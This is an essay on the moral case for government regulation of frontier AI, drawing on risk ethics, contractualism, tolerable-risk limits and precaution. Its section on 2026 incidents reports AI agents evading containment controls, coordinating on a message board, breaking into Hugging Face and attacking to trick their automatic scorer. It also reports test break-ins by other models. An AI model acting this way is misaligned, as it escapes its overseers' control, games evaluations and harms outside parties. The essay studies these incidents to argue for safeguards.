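# Moral arguments for government regulation of advanced AI

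## What it means to say that regulating AI is a moral duty

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those soon to follow. The few companies that train these systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, are usually called developers. Governments have argued for years about whether to regulate advanced AI, mostly in terms of costs, benefits and national advantage. Some people go further and hold that governments have a moral obligation to regulate it, so that a government that fails to do so commits a wrong, much as it would if it let landlords ignore the fire code. They usually want binding rules, which the law sets and enforces with penalties. Voluntary commitments are weaker, since they are public promises that companies make and no law enforces.

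The claim became more urgent in 2026, as AI systems got much better at things that can hurt people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by December 1 two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help, although nobody had deliberately built in a vulnerability. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get them to do. Outside the simulations, an OpenAI model had already escaped from a cybersecurity test in July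 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Williams, *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (The Week, 2026) describes how, by late September, leading researchers were warning that AI could wipe out humanity within the decade and executives at several developers were asking for a slowdown. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits in November. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination and for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, and asked for practical solutions to follow.

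### Economic, prudential and moral reasons

People who agree that the law should restrain developers often have quite different reasons, and these differences matter in deciding how strict the law should be.

One economic argument for regulation starts from market failure, in which buyers and sellers each pursue their own interest and leave society worse off than it needs to be. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2010), lists three categories that American regulators look for in its guidelines for economic analysis: externalities, market power, and inadequate or lopsided information. An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, a dye works may pollute the water of people downstream who neither make nor buy its cloth. The economist Arthur Pigou justified taxes as a way to correct such failures, since a firm that must pay for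 the damage has a reason to take it into account. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI and notes that a tax based on too low an estimate of the external cost leaves part of the externality unpriced. Such an underestimate is easy to make for AI because nobody has yet seen its worst effects.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant whose view of AI developers resembles the dye works example. The expert argued that a developer stands to gain trillions of dollars by automating the economy but would never pay for the casualties if the same system got out of control. The expert called this "privatized profits but socialized harms" and thought it pushes every developer to rush and spend too little on safety.

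A prudential reason appeals to a nation's own interest, such as its security, its lead over rivals or the health of its stock market. Such reasons can count against regulation as easily as for it. According to a *Politico* column that The Week summarizes, many Trump administration officials fear that a pause in AI development would help China and sink a stock market heavy with AI companies.

A moral reason to regulate AI is that people have a claim to the protection. On the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to the first to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, so an employer who withholds them wrongs her in particular, whatever the effect on the economy. To say that people have a claim to AI regulation is to say that a government which withholds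 it wrongs them in the same way. In *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) gives examples of moral reasons that can conflict with efficiency. The law forbids discrimination by race or sex even where discriminating would be "efficient" on some other measure. Judges and politicians should also keep deciding questions about people's rights even if a machine would decide better, because the public can hold an office-holder to account. Official practice allows for reasons other than efficiency. EPA mentions privacy, personal freedom and the removal of distributional unfairness as possible purposes of a rule, and the US Department of Transportation's FAQ, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, confirms that an agency may base a rule on a need other than market failure.

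A hypothetical case shows how the three fit together. A developer has trained a model that could help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, and it worries that thieves will copy the model. It could spend $10 million on security that lowers the chance of a leak by one percentage point. A leak would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $5 billion. The extra security is worth $2 million to the company (1% of $200 million), so the company sensibly declines to buy it. It is worth $52 million to society, more than five times its price. The $50 million difference is benefit that the company has no financial reason to count. Lawsuits may not fix this because, as EPA notes of pollution, externalities persist where it is hard to link an activity to damage that comes much later or somewhere else. A hospital attacked two years after the theft would struggle to prove which model the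 attackers used.

In this case, an economist, a national security adviser and a moral philosopher could all support the same law for different reasons. The economist wants the company to take the $5 billion into account. The adviser wants to keep the model from a hostile state. The philosopher thinks the patients have a claim to protection from a danger that someone else created for profit.

If the thieves instead attack hospitals only in a distant country, the argument from national interest mostly no longer applies, and neither does the economic one if officials count only costs at home, but the patients' claim is as strong as before. If the thief is a foreign competitor who uses the model only to sell a cheaper product, there is a prudential reason to prevent the leak, but it is hard to identify anyone outside the company whom the leak wrongs, and its customers may even gain. If the law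 makes the developer carry insurance that compensates every victim in full, an economist may be satisfied, but someone who believes the patients had a right not to be put in danger will not be.

These kinds of reasons overlap more than the example suggests. Someone who thinks morality is entirely about people's welfare will already regard a $5 billion externality as a moral problem, and a government arguably has a moral duty to look after its own country's interests. But it is still useful to ask which kind of reason an argument for regulation rests on, because a moral claim doesn't stop applying when the market prices the harm or the national interest changes.

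### Duties, permissions and duties that can lose

Showing that regulation would protect people's claims does not yet show that a government must regulate. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, distinguishes a duty to regulate from a permission to regulate. On the traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), every act is either obligatory, impermissible or optional. If O(r) means "the government ought to regulate", then a duty to regulate is O(r). A permission to regulate is only the absence of a duty to refrain, or not-O(not-r), which is true both when regulating is obligatory and when it is optional. An argument that developers have no right to be left alone, for example, removes an objection to regulating but establishes only a permission, so a government could accept the argument and still not regulate.

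Hardly anyone who asserts a duty to regulate AI thinks it holds whatever the consequences. The usual model for a duty with exceptions comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who objected to Immanuel Kant's view that lying is always wrong. Ross thought you may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists the five basic duties he recognized: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return benefits, to do good and to avoid harming others. None is absolute, so one has to weigh the duties that count for an act against those that count against it to find out what one ought to do. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally more pressing than the duty to do good, unless the good was very much greater.

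Philosophers call a duty of this kind defeasible, meaning that it holds unless a stronger moral reason outweighs it. If governments have a defeasible duty to regulate advanced AI, a critic cannot refute it just by naming a drawback of regulation. The drawback has to be morally serious enough to outweigh the duty. Lower profits for a developer probably would not be enough on their own, but a long delay to a cure might be. Defenders of regulation must also weigh the competing reasons, so they cannot settle the matter just by pointing to a possible victim.

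A government with a defeasible duty to regulate, unlike one that is merely permitted to, needs an excuse for not regulating. Even a good excuse does not remove the original reason to regulate. Ross insisted that the considerations behind his duties are real features of a situation, not illusions that further thought dispels. It seems to follow that a government that rightly rejects one rule as too damaging still has a reason to look for another way to protect people.

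### The five-step argument

Moral arguments for regulating AI begin in very different places, from human rights to Catholic social teaching, but most of them take the same form:

1. Something morally serious is at stake.
2. Someone has a duty to act.
3. That duty falls on the state.
4. Carrying it out requires binding rules.
5. The proposed rules are proportionate, meaning that they do enough good to justify their costs.

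Each step needs its own support, and a critic can reject any one while accepting the rest. Disagreements about AI regulation are therefore easier to locate than they first appear.

Some critics deny that the stakes are as high as the alarmed say. President Trump has dismissed the warnings from AI insiders as a "HOAX", and the columnist Megan McArdle, who wants the parties to work together on the issue, still sees reasons to doubt the developers' worst fears, according to The Week. Others might accept the stakes but deny that anyone has a duty. They could argue that earthquakes are morally serious too, because they kill people, but nobody wrongs the victims by failing to prevent one. That argument is weaker for AI, because companies build it on purpose and could build it differently.

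Placing the duty on the state has fairly strong support in human rights doctrine. The first of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, reproduced in Shift's *State Duty to Protect*, holds that states must protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report on organizations that buy and use AI, an expert group notes that the duty applies to every stage of an AI system's life. But the principle concerns human rights abuses, and showing that a small chance of a catastrophe counts as one takes further argument. Companies also have their own responsibility to respect rights under the same principles. The philosopher Thomas Ferretti, in Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, argues that governments and the private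 sector should work together on the ethical problems of AI, which raises the question of how much of the duty belongs to each. Another question is which government should act. EPA asks federal officials to show why a federal remedy is better than leaving the problem to courts, states or private parties, and observes that problems that cross borders often need action at the higher level.

Many moderate critics accept the argument up to the claim that binding rules are needed. Guiding Principle 1 calls for "effective policies, legislation, regulations and adjudication" but doesn't specify the mix. Chesterman points out that "regulation" can mean legal commands, any state influence, including through money, or even market pressure. So someone could accept that the state must protect people from advanced AI but think it should do so by funding safety research and encouraging common standards.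 Anyone arguing for binding rules has to show that such gentler means would not be enough.

Proportionality is the step that depends most on the details of a bill. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that badly designed rules can suppress innovation and protect established companies. It draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that firms with a great deal at stake will work harder to shape the rules than consumers who each have little at stake. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which the rules come to serve the regulated firms. A rule can also push the activity elsewhere. Chesterman recalls that American stem cell researchers fell behind their foreign colleagues after the United States limited such research in 2001. A government can also aim at the wrong target. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) says she thinks self-serving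 hype around the Hugging Face breach is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Someone can raise any of these objections and still accept that governments have a duty to act.

### The rules at issue

"Regulation" covers measures so unlike each other that a vote for or against it in general means very little. The main kinds of binding rule, roughly from light to heavy, are these:

| Kind of rule | What the law requires of a developer | What the developer may still do |
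|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, test results or serious incidents | Build and release what it likes, if it reports honestly |
| Independent testing | Let outside experts examine its models | Build what it likes, though a release may have to wait for results |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause | Build and release what it likes, at its own expense if things go wrong |
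| Licensing | Get official approval before it trains or releases certain models | Work freely below the threshold, and above it only with approval |
| Limits on training or pace | Stay under a ceiling on computing power, capability or speed of progress | Work freely below the ceiling |

The order is only rough, since a developer might well prefer a lenient license to unlimited liability for a disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, favors strict liability for frontier AI. Courts apply this standard to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, who must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable care. An analysis of liability law in Lawfare gives liability an important but secondary role, and probably favors regulation by a public agency if only one of the two is possible. At the far end of the scale, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit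 Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

A sound argument may support only one of these forms of regulation. If the problem is that the public knows too little about what developers are doing, disclosure addresses it, and a licensing system would need further justification. If the problem is harm to outsiders, liability or a Pigouvian tax may be enough, as long as the victims can be identified and the company can pay. That condition fails for the largest harms. As the anonymous expert observed, a developer whose system caused human extinction would never have to pay for it, so anyone worried mainly about extinction has to rely on rules that apply beforehand, such as testing, licenses or limits. Those rules are more expensive and restrict freedom more, so they need a stronger case that they are proportionate.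 Someone can believe that governments have a clear duty to make developers report accidents without being at all persuaded by Miotti's ban.

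## Exposing people to risks they have not accepted

A government needs a reason to interfere with companies that have so far hurt few people. The harm principle of the British philosopher John Stuart Mill may provide one. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the state may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He would probably have opposed interfering with a developer that endangered only its own willing engineers.

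Mill applied the principle to risk as well as actual harm. He wrote that a "definite risk of damage" to other people takes an act out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law. Police can arrest a drunk driver who would have got home safely, because the driver put everyone else on the road in danger. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

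On its own, the principle only permits governments to interfere. Mill warned that the probability of damage to others does not always justify interference, even though nothing else can. An argument that governments have a duty to interfere must also show that the people in danger have a claim to protection. Mill also thought the law should generally hold people responsible for harm they cause, but only in exceptional cases for harm they fail to prevent.

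### The risks and harms so far

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case of a developer endangering outsiders by accident. OpenAI was testing unreleased models on difficult hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledged that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions.

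Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. They covered only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had set, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of these later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce answers to the test problems. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, the investigators said in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

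OpenAI was slow to recognize what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer and took until July 20 to find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

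Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the accident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast about a competitor's accident, though he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests.

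Courts are now considering harms of a different kind. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school and shot herself. Months earlier she had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged her account, and its staff reviewed and banned it but did not tell the police, according to CIVICUS's *AI Governance* (2026), an interview with the AI policy researcher Caio Machado. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported another 30 on September 2, from school staff and students. British Columbia later sued too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*), bringing the total to 38.

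The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes the survivors' allegation that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The plaintiffs also allege that company leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting at the time, but that it would report them under its new criteria. OpenAI still faced all 38 suits in late November.

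If the allegations are true, Tumbler Ridge is mostly an example of failing to prevent harm, which Mill treated as the exception. A person carried out the killings, and the central complaint is that OpenAI did not report her. That makes legal intervention harder to justify than in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's own test created the danger. A duty to report would also affect innocent users. Machado warns that a broad duty could lead companies to send the police ambiguous conversations, including those of people who are writing fiction or describing a fear. But OpenAI was more than a bystander, since it ran the service, had already judged the account bad enough to ban, and alone set the threshold for reporting.

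The largest risks are still predictions. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that he thinks current risks are low and that the danger lies in future systems without proper safeguards.

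Other estimates are in a similar range. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

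These statements have moral weight even if the numbers are rough, because they show that people inside the companies know about the danger. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes people as reckless if they know about a risk and do not take adequate precautions, for example by driving a car they know has bad brakes. A developer whose senior safety staff fear extinction cannot claim to be unaware of the danger, but it can still argue that its precautions are adequate. The dispute is then about how much risk is too much.

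### Why the law cannot forbid every risk

A rule against exposing others to any risk without their agreement would make almost every activity wrong, as the American philosopher Robert Nozick explained in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If killing you violates your rights, how small a chance of killing you also violates them? If any chance does, nobody may drive through your town, since every car slightly raises your risk of being killed.

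Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, follows Nozick in thinking that a theory of rights cannot supply a probability, such as one in a million, below which the law could ignore a risk. On the traditional view, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a fortune does. Since the theory sets no minimum size for a harm that violates rights, it has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability.

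Requiring everyone's permission does not work either. Hansson observes that you could then veto my driving and I could veto your coal fire, until nobody could do anything. Applied to AI, the same rule would let one person stop a project that eight billion others wanted. So a defender of regulation needs a standard for acceptable risk that permits driving but still gives grounds for regulating AI.

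### Paying for the risk

Nozick's own answer relies on compensation. The law could allow a risky act if the person who does it pays whoever gets hurt, or pays everyone in danger whether they get hurt or not. But Nozick did not think payment always makes an act permissible. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you fairly for it, people would live in fear, and paying those whose arms were broken would not compensate everyone else for that fear. He thought this fear could justify prohibiting such acts.

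Nozick added that people who forbid a risky act for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they restrict. If the law bars a man with epilepsy from driving, which nearly everyone else may do, the people made safer should compensate him for his disadvantage. Nozick did not extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers or use an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process. Only a few companies train frontier models, so training one looks more like the manufacturing process than like driving. Under Nozick's principle, the public would probably owe developers nothing for restricting it.

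Compensation works quite well for the Hugging Face breach, in which the victim was a company that could calculate its losses and OpenAI could afford to pay. It works less well for Tumbler Ridge, because a court can award money to the wounded and to grieving families but cannot compensate the people who died. It would not work at all for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

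Paying people in advance avoids the problem of compensating dead victims, but it would be enormously expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept $100 for each 1-in-100,000 chance of death. That is $10 million per expected death, roughly in line with the values that American regulators use. A person who faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of death every year would then be owed $10,000 a year. For a billion people, the bill would be $10 trillion a year, about five times the $2 trillion that, according to Nolan, investors might think Anthropic is worth. Many people would refuse the money anyway, and if the buyer sets the price and they cannot refuse it, they have hardly agreed to the risk.

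### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can be overridden, but whoever wants to override it has to justify doing so to the person in danger. He tests simpler rules for when this is justified before reaching his own.

A rule that allowed any risk whose total benefit outweighed it would let society sacrifice one person for the convenience of many. Hansson gives the example of a factory that benefits a whole country while the people living next to it breathe the fumes. But requiring every risk to benefit the person it endangers would forbid ordinary driving, since a stranger's car trip puts you in danger and gives you nothing. You do gain from a system in which you and the stranger may both drive. The risks exchanged can also be of different kinds. You may live near a factory that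 makes something you never buy, while people far away live near one whose products you use.

Even a system that benefits everyone could be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

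Advanced AI is harder to justify as a fair exchange of risks and benefits than driving is. Most adults in rich countries can drive, so they impose roughly the same risk on others as they bear themselves, but hardly anyone can train a frontier model. An engineer at an AI company and a farmer without internet access face the same chance of extinction, yet the engineer may own shares worth millions while the farmer may gain nothing from AI for years. Rules requiring developers to reduce the danger and share the gains more widely would make the exchange fairer.

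Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and its vagueness is a weakness. He does not say how to measure a fair share, and a developer could argue that free chatbots and future medicines already provide one. But on his view the developer has to make that argument to each exposed person, and showing a net benefit to the world as a whole is not enough.

### What each person could reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon also makes justification to each individual central to morality. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' reasons count, so small complaints do not add up. It would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer,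 2025) gives this example and explains how contractualists disagree about risk.

Philosophers disagree about when to measure a person's burden. People who never fly but live under a flight path might each face a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. Johann Frick and others judge this risk ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome. Each person then has only a tiny complaint, so flights may go ahead. The alternative is to judge ex post, as if the expected outcome had already happened. If ten million people live under the path, about ten will probably be hurt, and each has a much stronger complaint than a passenger who has to stay home. Judging ex post would therefore ground the planes, which most people find too strict.

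This disagreement may matter least for the largest risk, extinction. Endörfer suggests that the ex post view gives a harm full weight when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Falling debris meets this condition when enough people are below, because it strikes people separately and somebody will be hit. Extinction strikes everyone or no one, so if its probability is 1%, there is a 99% chance that nobody has any complaint, and even a defender of the ex post view may discount the harm. The two views differ over ordinary harms from products with very many users. It may be nearly certain that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people will play some part in somebody's death, although the chance for any one person is tiny.

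Contractualists can assess regulation by comparing a principle that lets developers decide how much risk to impose with one that requires outside approval. If approval is required, investors lose some profit and everyone waits longer for new products. Most people could reasonably say that this is a smaller burden than an unchecked 1% chance of death. But someone with a fatal illness that faster progress might cure has a serious reason to object to the delay, so the conclusion depends partly on how many people would die because of it.

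The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit air travel provided that airlines meet standards of care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer thinks the ex ante view has trouble explaining why the injured would have that claim. If a lost arm is worth $1 million, the view implies that a one-in-a-million chance of losing one is worth $1, which would be a callous offer to someone who has lost an arm. Nobody can be compensated after extinction, so only the standards of care remain. Contractualists therefore have their own reason to want safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

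An ordinary person can do little to enforce these claims alone, because she cannot inspect a developer's tests and may never learn that she was in danger. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, treat protecting fundamental rights as primarily the state's duty. They argue that one of the main reasons for the state to prevent harm from automated decisions, such as scoring and ranking people, is that the harm is hard to recognize afterwards. This reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a harm that would leave no one alive to recognize it.

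### How much risk is tolerable

Regulators have had to quantify acceptable risk in other industries. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public when an industry imposes the risk on them in the wider interest of society, and 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE regards a risk of around 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limits, it expects companies to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

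Suppose that advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, with the same risk each year. If *p* is the yearly risk, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.99, so *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Because everyone would die, this is also each person's yearly risk. It is ten times HSE's limit for the public and about equal to its limit for workers, who at least know about the danger and are paid for it.

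| Chance of extinction over ten years | Each person's yearly risk of death | Compared with HSE's limit for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 95 | about 100 times the limit |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the limit |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 | at the limit |
| 0.001% | about 1 in 1,000,000 | one hundredth of the limit |

The chance over the decade would have to be about 0.1% or less to meet the limit. Hubinger's estimate is at least a hundred times higher.

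HSE did not design these limits for human extinction, and the comparison probably makes the risk from AI look more acceptable than it is. The yearly limit applies to one person's chance of death and does not account for how many others die at the same time. Under HSE's separate test for disasters, the risk of an accident at a single industrial site killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is higher than 1 in 5,000 per year. A 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction is five times that limit, and extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many people. Averages are also less reassuring for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because random effects have no chance to cancel out. Hansson points out that they do cancel out over many traffic accidents, which is why a policy of minimizing expected deaths works for traffic.

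However, HSE's numbers show what risks a British regulator has been willing to accept, and Hansson warns against confusing accepted risks with acceptable ones. Orwat and colleagues describe setting acceptable levels of risk as a value judgment and worry about who gets to make it. The limits still help check whether a government is consistent. A government that would shut a chemical plant for exposing its neighbors to a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death needs to explain why it lets an AI company expose them to the same risk.

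*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point. Its experts considered 24 risks and gave five of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Under many existing risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance over five years would count as "intolerable" and would probably make precautions mandatory. A catastrophe in this sense need not kill everyone, so these figures do not belong in the table.

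### Doubtful numbers, shared benefits and consent

The calculation depends on a probability that, critics can fairly say, nobody knows. HSE can draw on records of how often valves fail and tanks explode, but there are no such records for superintelligent systems. Axios notes that inside a lab, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Some security experts also consider the recent break-ins less significant than Hubinger and Coxon do. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, for which better security practices may be the more attainable remedy. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that agreement doesn't settle much because neither group has ever seen the event it is forecasting.

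The conclusion does not need the 10% figure to be accurate, though critics are right that nobody should treat it as a measurement. If Hubinger is ten times too pessimistic, the risk is 1%, which is still ten times over the limit. He would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for the risk to be tolerable by HSE's standard, and the critics have no better data to show that he is. If the uncertainty is too great for any estimate to mean much, the argument has to rest on what governments should do when probabilities are unknown. Dinaburg's point is about which rules to adopt. Someone who sees the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary security failure still has a reason to require better security, since Hugging Face suffered the breach either way.

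A developer might also reply that the people in danger stand to gain from AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 8 in every 1,000 people die each year, so an AI that prevented an eighth of those deaths would save as many people each year as a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction would kill on average. This is a serious argument for counting the benefits as well as the risks.

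But some people would gain less than the average. A ten-year-old in a rich country has only about a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a given year. Even if AI abolished every cause of childhood death, that would offset only a tenth of the risk AI poses to her over the decade, and benefits later in life or of other kinds would have to offset the rest. A seventy-year-old might gladly accept the same gamble. Hansson's rule requires a justification that works for both of them. The developer's reply also compares having AI with having none, but under most regulation people would still have AI, built more carefully. To defend the present level of risk, a developer would have to show that safer methods, such as better tests or slower training, could not deliver the same benefits.

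The last defense is that people have accepted the risk by choosing to use AI. This is partly true of harms to users themselves. A company that signs up for an AI agent after a clear warning about its mistakes has accepted at least some of the danger. But the defense hardly applies to the cases above. Hugging Face did not consent to an attack by an unreleased model that another company was testing privately. The students at Tumbler Ridge did not accept the risk of a shooting, even if some of them used ChatGPT for homework. Nor does using AI amount to accepting a risk of extinction, because a person who gave up every AI product would face the same risk and has no way to refuse it.

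Voting could supply something closer to consent. People cannot each negotiate with OpenAI, but they can elect a legislature that decides how much risk developers may impose and on what terms. On this view, a law limiting the risk would be partly a way for the public to accept what remains. Without such a law, the companies set the limit themselves. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But voters in one country cannot consent for people in another. An act of Congress might show that Americans had accepted a 0.1% chance of extinction, but Nigerians and Brazilians would face the same chance without having had a vote.

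## Acting before the harm is proved

If nobody can reliably estimate the danger from advanced AI, a government cannot decide whether to act by checking if the estimated risk exceeds a limit. Environmental regulators have faced this problem for decades, and many rely on the precautionary principle, the view that a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm or knows its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what happens without this principle. Regulators did little before scientists proved the link to lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

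### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on the environment produced in 1992. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could still decline to act on the grounds that a measure costs too much or that the threat is too slight.

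The American legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version. He still finds it useful, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure there was a problem. Opponents of AI rules have argued similarly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which complained that a California safety bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok".

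Scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the standard strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Under a rule like this, a developer would have to show that its model was safe, whereas normally the government has to show that a product is dangerous. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice gave one reason for shifting the burden in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, which is that the party creating a danger often has most of the information about it. AI developers, too, have most of the information about the dangers of their models.

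The burden on a developer depends on what it has to show. Probably nobody could prove that a frontier model will never contribute to a disaster, so a government that required such proof would in effect ban these models. If it required only good results on a fixed set of tests, most developers could comply.

There are many versions in between, and Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that AI agents can get around their controls and attack outsiders, but much weaker evidence that they could wipe out humanity. On Sunstein's scale, it easily supports rules on security and reporting, but a ban on superintelligence would need stronger evidence.

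### Acting on the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to work out when a government should go beyond the weak version and plan for the worst. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. Most people would find that far too cautious, since the second option could give them more than twice as much.

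Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet conditions he takes from the American philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities;
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject could turn out unacceptably badly;
- the threat is realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example.

Advanced AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities, because nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against past cases. Sunstein's later article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible case in which people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. But a defender of regulation can either rely on this condition or argue that the risk is far above what a regulator would tolerate, not both.

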